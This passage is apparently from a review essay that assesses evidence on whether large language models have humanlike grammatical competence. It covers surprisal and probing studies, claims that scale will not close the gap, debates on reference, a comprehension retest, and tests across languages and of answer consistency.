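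Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, asked whether ungrammaticality raises surprisal in a way that other oddities do not. Günther was also part of this group. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as one in which John craves a glass of "cold water", and varied the last two words:

| Ending | Type of change |
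|---|---|
| cold beer | less frequent, but normal |
| water cold | ungrammatical |
| cold tears | grammatical, but odd in practice |
| cold laptops | grammatical, but nonsensical |

In all eight open models tested, "beer" endings raised surprisal much less than any of the other three. The ungrammatical endings were no more surprising than the "tears" endings, and the "laptops" endings were more surprising than either. The researchers compare treating surprisal as a sign of ungrammaticality to diagnosing post-traumatic stress from a life-satisfaction questionnaire. People with the disorder may well score lower, but so do many people without it.

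This is a good argument against treating high surprisal as proof of an error. It is a weaker argument against minimal pairs, because "cold laptops" expresses a far less likely message than "cold water", and the 2025 theory predicts that such a difference can outweigh grammar. When only the word order changed and the message stayed the same, the models on average strongly favoured the grammatical order. Leivada, Montero and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of ungrammaticality, and that adjectives normally follow nouns in Spanish, which multilingual models also learn. They recommend other methods, including examining more closely what happens inside the models.

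### Grammaticality inside the models

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a sentence as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes its probabilities from these numbers, which can also contain information that the probabilities obscure. Researchers look for such information by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this for grammaticality in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. Their group includes Roger Levy, who co-wrote the 2024 critique, and they accept that raw probabilities poorly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

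They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and old books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then recorded the hidden state *h* at the last token of each sentence, usually the full stop, and trained a classifier on these states to tell originals from damaged copies. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so it can do little more than find a direction along which the hidden states of the two groups differ. Another AI model checked a sample and labelled about 94% of the damaged sentences in it unacceptable.

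The real test was on collections of sentences that the classifier had not trained on, with much subtler errors. These are the English results for six open models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. The ranges cover the 95% confidence intervals of all six:

| Test | Sentence probability | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs (accuracy) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, single sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
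| CoLA, single sentences (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The improvement extends to two phenomena from the follow-up study. On BLiMP's negative polarity sentences, AUC rose from 0.56–0.59 to 0.70–0.81. On its anaphora sentences, AUC rose from 0.65–0.69 to 0.78–0.93, though probabilities were still slightly better at ranking the anaphora pairs.

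Wang and colleagues also tested the classifier on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was less plausible, such as an actor winning a battle rather than an award. It did worse than sentence probability on these pairs, as one would hope of a measure of grammar, and this result partly addresses the concern about "cold laptops". The classifier's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, and adding probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance.

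Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of grammaticality. They found this direction using example sentences from linguistics publications, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. They counted a probe as working on a set if it was significantly more accurate than one built from shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. By this standard, the probe worked on 13% of the sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% in the largest, which has 14 billion. The standard doesn't require near-perfect judgments, and in five of the strongest models, successful English probes were right about 67% of the time.

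Li and Kim's most useful experiment separated grammaticality from probability. They built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe that detected only probability should have failed. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model. Grammaticality was less clearly separated from general acceptability, since some grammar probes also responded to properties such as plausibility. When the researchers removed what the two had in common, the probes kept most of their ability to detect ungrammatical sentences. In the smaller models, probabilities were still better than probes at ranking pairs of sentences.

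These experiments make it hard to argue that language models represent no distinction between grammatical and merely likely sentences. They don't show that the distinction is humanlike, because neither team compared the classifiers' errors with people's. A classifier's ability to detect information in a hidden state also doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

Wang and colleagues' results give some support to the original complaint about yes-or-no questions. They asked the same six models directly whether sentences were acceptable, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the classifier was more accurate than the models' answers on every collection. But these were small models without the further training that chatbots receive, so the gap may be narrower in a system such as ChatGPT-4.

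## The claim that scale will not close the gap

In the follow-up study, Dentella and colleagues did more than compare the chatbots of September 2023 with people. They also predicted that larger models would keep falling short. Their argument has four steps:

1. ChatGPT-4, the largest of the three models, did best, so scale matters.
2. ChatGPT-4 still differed from people, with lower accuracy on ungrammatical sentences and more changes of answer.
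3. These differences seem to be differences of "kind, not scale", because models and people learn language in different ways.
4. More training will therefore probably reduce the differences, but is unlikely to remove them completely.

The researchers call it "possible but unlikely" that scaling alone will be enough. But their experiment concerns scaling the number of parameters, while this forecast, at the end of their article, concerns scaling the amount of training data. A developer can increase one without the other, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of increasing data alone.

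### From a gap in scores to a difference of kind

A remaining gap is weak evidence that models differ from people in kind, because models that came steadily closer to human judgment as they grew would still accept too many ungrammatical sentences until they were large enough. To distinguish a difference of kind from one of degree, researchers would need to see accuracy level off below the human score, or find that models fail on sentences that people find easy. The follow-up study could show neither, because it tested only two clearly different model sizes and compared average scores.

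Dentella and colleagues also argue that ChatGPT-4 does not encode the structural generalisations behind grammatical sentences, because it spots errors imperfectly and less well than people do. But an ability can be unreliable without being absent, and nobody infers that people lack English grammar, though they made more mistakes overall than ChatGPT-4. Later experiments on smaller models found information about grammaticality in their hidden states that did not show up in their answers.

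The case for a difference in kind therefore depends on the researchers' account of learning. Even if that account is right, two different ways of learning can produce the same ability. The differences they describe apply to both ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, yet ChatGPT-4 was much more accurate. The account doesn't explain why improvement should stop short of the human level.

### Human errors and model errors

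Dentella and colleagues attribute people's mistakes to performance rather than to a lack of competence. They do not make the same allowance for models, because there is no clear theory of what limits a model's abilities.

There is a reasonable case for this asymmetry, because psycholinguists have independent evidence that memory limits affect how people read nested clauses. In a separate article on comprehension, Dentella, Günther, Leivada and two co-authors add that people can correct a hasty first reading by reflecting on the sentence, and that systematic model errors have no comparable explanation.

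But the grammar experiment did not test whether people's errors disappear on reflection, and some people accepted every anaphora sentence in all ten presentations. Models also have known sources of error that have little to do with grammar, such as the wording of the question and random sampling. Dentella and colleagues challenge anyone who thinks models have humanlike competence to explain why the models' answers are less stable than people's. Sampling can explain much of that instability, but not why a model would give the same wrong answer ten times.

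Researchers could test both people and models by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the errors go away. For people, that might mean more time or a chance to reread. For models, it might mean a clearer question, less randomness or room to work through the sentence before answering.

### Negative evidence

Negative evidence is information that a sentence is not part of a language, such as a correction. According to Dentella and colleagues, children learn language without it, whereas models receive it in training, particularly through RLHF. As evidence for the claim about models, they cite a July 2023 reply from ChatGPT-3.5, according to which its training data included "grammatically correct and grammatically incorrect sentences" and it had learned from the contrast.

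That reply is poor evidence, because a chatbot generates a description of its training in the same way as any other text, without consulting a record of what its developers did. The data probably did contain mistakes, since people make them online, but a mistake is negative evidence only if something marks it as a mistake. RLHF uses rankings of whole answers, which provide only very indirect evidence about grammar.

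Lupyan, who co-wrote the 2024 critique of the first grammar study, describes preliminary tests in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that also suggest models don't need explicit instruction. Lupyan reports that models trained only to predict text struggle to judge whether a sentence is grammatical separately from whether it is meaningful. They seem to gain this ability after fine-tuning on small datasets that contain no grammaticality judgments.

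Negative evidence also doesn't explain why the models do worse than humans, because it should help them. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge this, and use it to argue that the models' failures are more serious than they look.

### The amount of data

Children learn a language from far fewer words than a model needs. Dentella and colleagues report that the model behind Bard had trained on 1.5 trillion words. A person who heard 20,000 words a day would need about 205,000 years to hear that many.

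The researchers connect this contrast to the "poverty of the stimulus", the argument that children hear too little to work out a grammar unless they are born with some of what they need. They point to two kinds of language whose creators developed more grammar than they were exposed to. Creoles are full languages that develop from the makeshift speech of people with no common language, and some sign languages, such as Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, arose spontaneously.

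This is strong evidence that people and current models learn with very different efficiency, but it is little evidence about what a model can do once it has learned. Someone who needs 200 driving lessons may end up driving as well as someone who needed 20. The difference in efficiency matters more for the claim that models can serve as theories of how children acquire language, and the models relevant to that claim are those trained on roughly as many words as a child encounters. Dentella and colleagues mention research on such models, but the ones they tested, Bard and two versions of ChatGPT, were trained on far more text.

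### Reference

The follow-up study's full title attributes the models' shortcomings to "impenetrable semantic reference". Reference is the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. Dentella and colleagues suggest that a model can put words in a suitable order without having access to what they stand for.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada draw on a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text, the form of language, cannot learn how that form relates to meaning. For example, a model's training data includes text about apples but no experience of seeing or eating one.

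In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply to a related argument with a thought experiment. Some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

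Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. He could not recognize Peano, and his one belief about him fits Gödel better, but the name "Peano" still refers to Peano when Luke uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, explain this by the name's history. Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. A model's training text has the same history, so a lack of contact with the world does not by itself prevent the model's words from referring.

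Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of a speech community, and perhaps on whether it can intend, even minimally, to use words as others do. They also point out that Bender and Koller were concerned with meaning more broadly, and with what a model can learn rather than what its words refer to.

In their rejoinder, *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accept that such histories matter for names and for words like "water", but object that most of language works differently. "Democracy" and "love" do not trace back to an object in the world. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a language model is not anywhere in the relevant sense. Their more fundamental objection is that people, not words, refer to things, and that models lack the intentions needed to do so.

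They also see a problem with Bender and Koller's position. If a model's sentence about Peano means nothing, then only a reader's interpretation can make it false, which makes it harder to fault a chatbot's output for being false.

This debate has little bearing on the claim about opacity. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that reference requires very little understanding, so a model's words could refer to Peano even if the model understood no more about Peano than Luke does. Dentella and colleagues ask whether the words mean anything *to the model*, a question they describe as debated.

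The link to grammar is less clear. A person can notice that a sentence about a shirt lacks a verb without ever having touched a shirt. Recognising that "ever" needs a negation in the right place depends on relations between words, and Mandelkern and Linzen think language models are well placed to learn such relations. In an informal experiment, Lupyan found that GPT-5 could write grammatical nonsense, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", about as well as adults could. If words really are opaque to models, that may explain some of their factual errors, but Dentella and colleagues do not show how it would lead a model to accept an ungrammatical sentence.

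### Limits added in the journal version

In the journal version, Dentella and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that human language is innate and do not support any particular theory of innateness. They also say that the results do not mean models are unable in principle to learn language, only that the models had not mastered it at that stage.

These qualifications are in tension with other parts of the article, where the researchers still write that models' failure to understand language makes it impossible for them to learn it "in a human-like sense". The two statements could both be true if a model can learn a language fully but in a different way from a child. The difference in kind would then lie in how models learn, which gives no reason to expect a permanent gap in test scores.

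### The comprehension study and its retest

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) had meanwhile tested whether models understand simple sentences, comparing seven models with 400 people. Their paper, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, appeared in Scientific Reports in November 2024. Elliot Murphy, who co-wrote the rejoinder on reference, was part of the team.

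In a typical item, the team stated that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. They asked each question several times and allowed either a one-word answer or a longer one. As a group, the models performed at chance. The best model, ChatGPT-4, scored 83%, while people scored about 90%.

The team also compared ChatGPT-4 with the best human participants, 51 of whom made no mistakes. But that comparison selects people for their perfect scores, so any model that made a single mistake would score lower.

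A preregistered retest, for which the researchers published their plan in advance, produced different results. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues released it in 2025 as a preprint titled *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues published an expanded version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, in March 2026. Two members of the team had co-written the 2024 critique.

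They suspected that people had done well by looking back at the statement while answering, so they gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together, and half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. They compared the participants' scores with the original one-word answers from GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-180B-Chat. They also tested o1-mini and, for the published version, GPT-5, which are both reasoning models that work through intermediate steps before they answer.

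| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without rereading | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| People, with rereading | 85.2% |
| o1-mini | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because listeners can't replay what they hear. But a model has the whole text available when it answers, so the restriction handicaps only people. In the journal version of the follow-up study, Dentella and colleagues similarly reply to the preprint that test conditions can widen or narrow the gap, and that some, such as a heavier load on memory, would let models outperform people.

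That is a fair response to the 73% figure, but if a change in conditions can reverse the gap, the gap is weaker evidence for a difference in kind. The response also does not account for the two reasoning models, which beat even the people who could reread. The questions may have been in those models' training data, since the comprehension study was already public.

The perfect scores don't show that scale closed the gap, either. OpenAI's o1-mini was the small version of its series, and its obvious difference from GPT-4 is that it reasons before answering. The forecast was only about scaling, so it could be correct even if other changes in training remove the gap. Reasoning before answering also resembles the reflection that Dentella, Günther and their co-authors credited to people and found missing in models.

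The retest also provides some of the item-by-item evidence the grammar experiment lacked. About 40% of the questions involved actions that people often return, such as kissing or hugging. Told that Mary kissed Alice, many people assume that Alice kissed Mary back, but under the answer key that inference is unwarranted. People made more mistakes on these questions, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. Llama-2-70B gave the right answer the higher probability on every question, but by a smaller margin on these. If people and models differed in kind, we would expect the opposite, though similar difficulties do not prove that they process sentences alike.

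Scoring also accounted for part of the original gap. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to check 840 of the models' longer answers. Using a threshold of 80% agreement, they rescored 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong. The net gain of 137 right answers would raise the models' accuracy on the 840 by about 16 percentage points.

### Other languages and invented words

Later work on grammar suggests that models do best where they have the most training text. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. Some sentences tested whether the models accept questions that move the right verb to the front. "Will the boy who is crying go outside?", for example, comes from "The boy who is crying will go outside", and the verb that moves is "will", not the first verb,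 "is". Linguists have long used such questions to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of structure.

GPT-4 matched the expected ratings on all the English questions of this type and on all the English parasitic gaps, in which one missing object is allowed only because another is missing too. On sentences such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", where "which book" is the object of both verbs, it matched 83% of the expected ratings in English but only 29% in Norwegian.

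Johnsen concludes that models can learn these patterns from text without built-in grammar. The result supports that, but it does not show what children need to learn them, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any child encounters. Johnsen also compared the ratings with values fixed in advance rather than with speakers' answers, so we can't tell how humanlike the ratings were.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested word formation in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. They gave six models and 160 people invented nouns in four languages and asked for the plurals, such as "sottles" for "sottle". Apart from BERT, an older model that failed in every language, the models did as well as people overall. In English they did better than people, who scored 84.8%, while Mistral scored 100%.

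The models performed worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages. The number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. Pantelidou and colleagues treat the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text, and conclude that the models resemble human competence only superficially.

The evidence for that pattern is thin, because it covers only four languages and the models did best in Spanish rather than in English, which has three times as many speakers. The conclusion also doesn't follow easily from the pattern, since a child who hears little Catalan will make more mistakes in it too. If the models' errors in Catalan come from a shortage of text, more text should reduce them, and the difference is then one of scale.

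Lupyan goes further and argues that using language is what counts. A five-year-old can hold a conversation but cannot explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a model's failure to explain this would not show that it lacks language. This is a good reason not to treat grammaticality judgments as a requirement for having language. It also limits what Lupyan can conclude from GPT-4's success at them, because if competent speakers can fail the test, a model's passing it is not clear evidence of competence.

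### Consistency in newer models

No known study has tested models released in 2025 or 2026 on the 40 sentences. The closest is a small part of the retest, in which Rakshit and colleagues collected judgments on seven difficult sentences similar to ones Dentella's team had used as illustrations. People disagreed with the linguists' answer on six of the seven. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to respond as an expert in generative syntax, the tradition Chomsky founded, it matched the linguists on five. Seven is too few to show whether the gap on ungrammatical sentences has closed.

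Newer models still change some answers when they repeat judgments on other tasks. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged persuasive replies in three separate runs. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer all three times in 89.8% of cases, and any two of its runs disagreed on at most 7.2%. This task differs too much from judging grammar to allow a direct comparison with ChatGPT-4, but GPT-5.5 was no more consistent than GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

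Instability can also be confined to a few questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked GPT-5 the same 16 questions about scientific papers. It answered 11 of them identically every time, and 92.3% of all its responses were stable.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), is the broadest recent test of consistency. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try has only an 89% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

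These results support the view that a model can score well on average and still answer unreliably. They are only weak evidence about grammar, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models fail it more often than they fail easy tasks in general.

Rakshit and colleagues doubt that comparing the stability of people's and models' answers is useful at all, partly because a model may treat a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong.

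Some evidence supports the view that size alone won't make models stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between a model's number of parameters and how firmly it holds to factual claims when challenged. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them more stable in most comparisons. The study did not test repeated grammaticality judgments, but it suggests that developers may have better ways to make a model's answers more stable than increasing its size.
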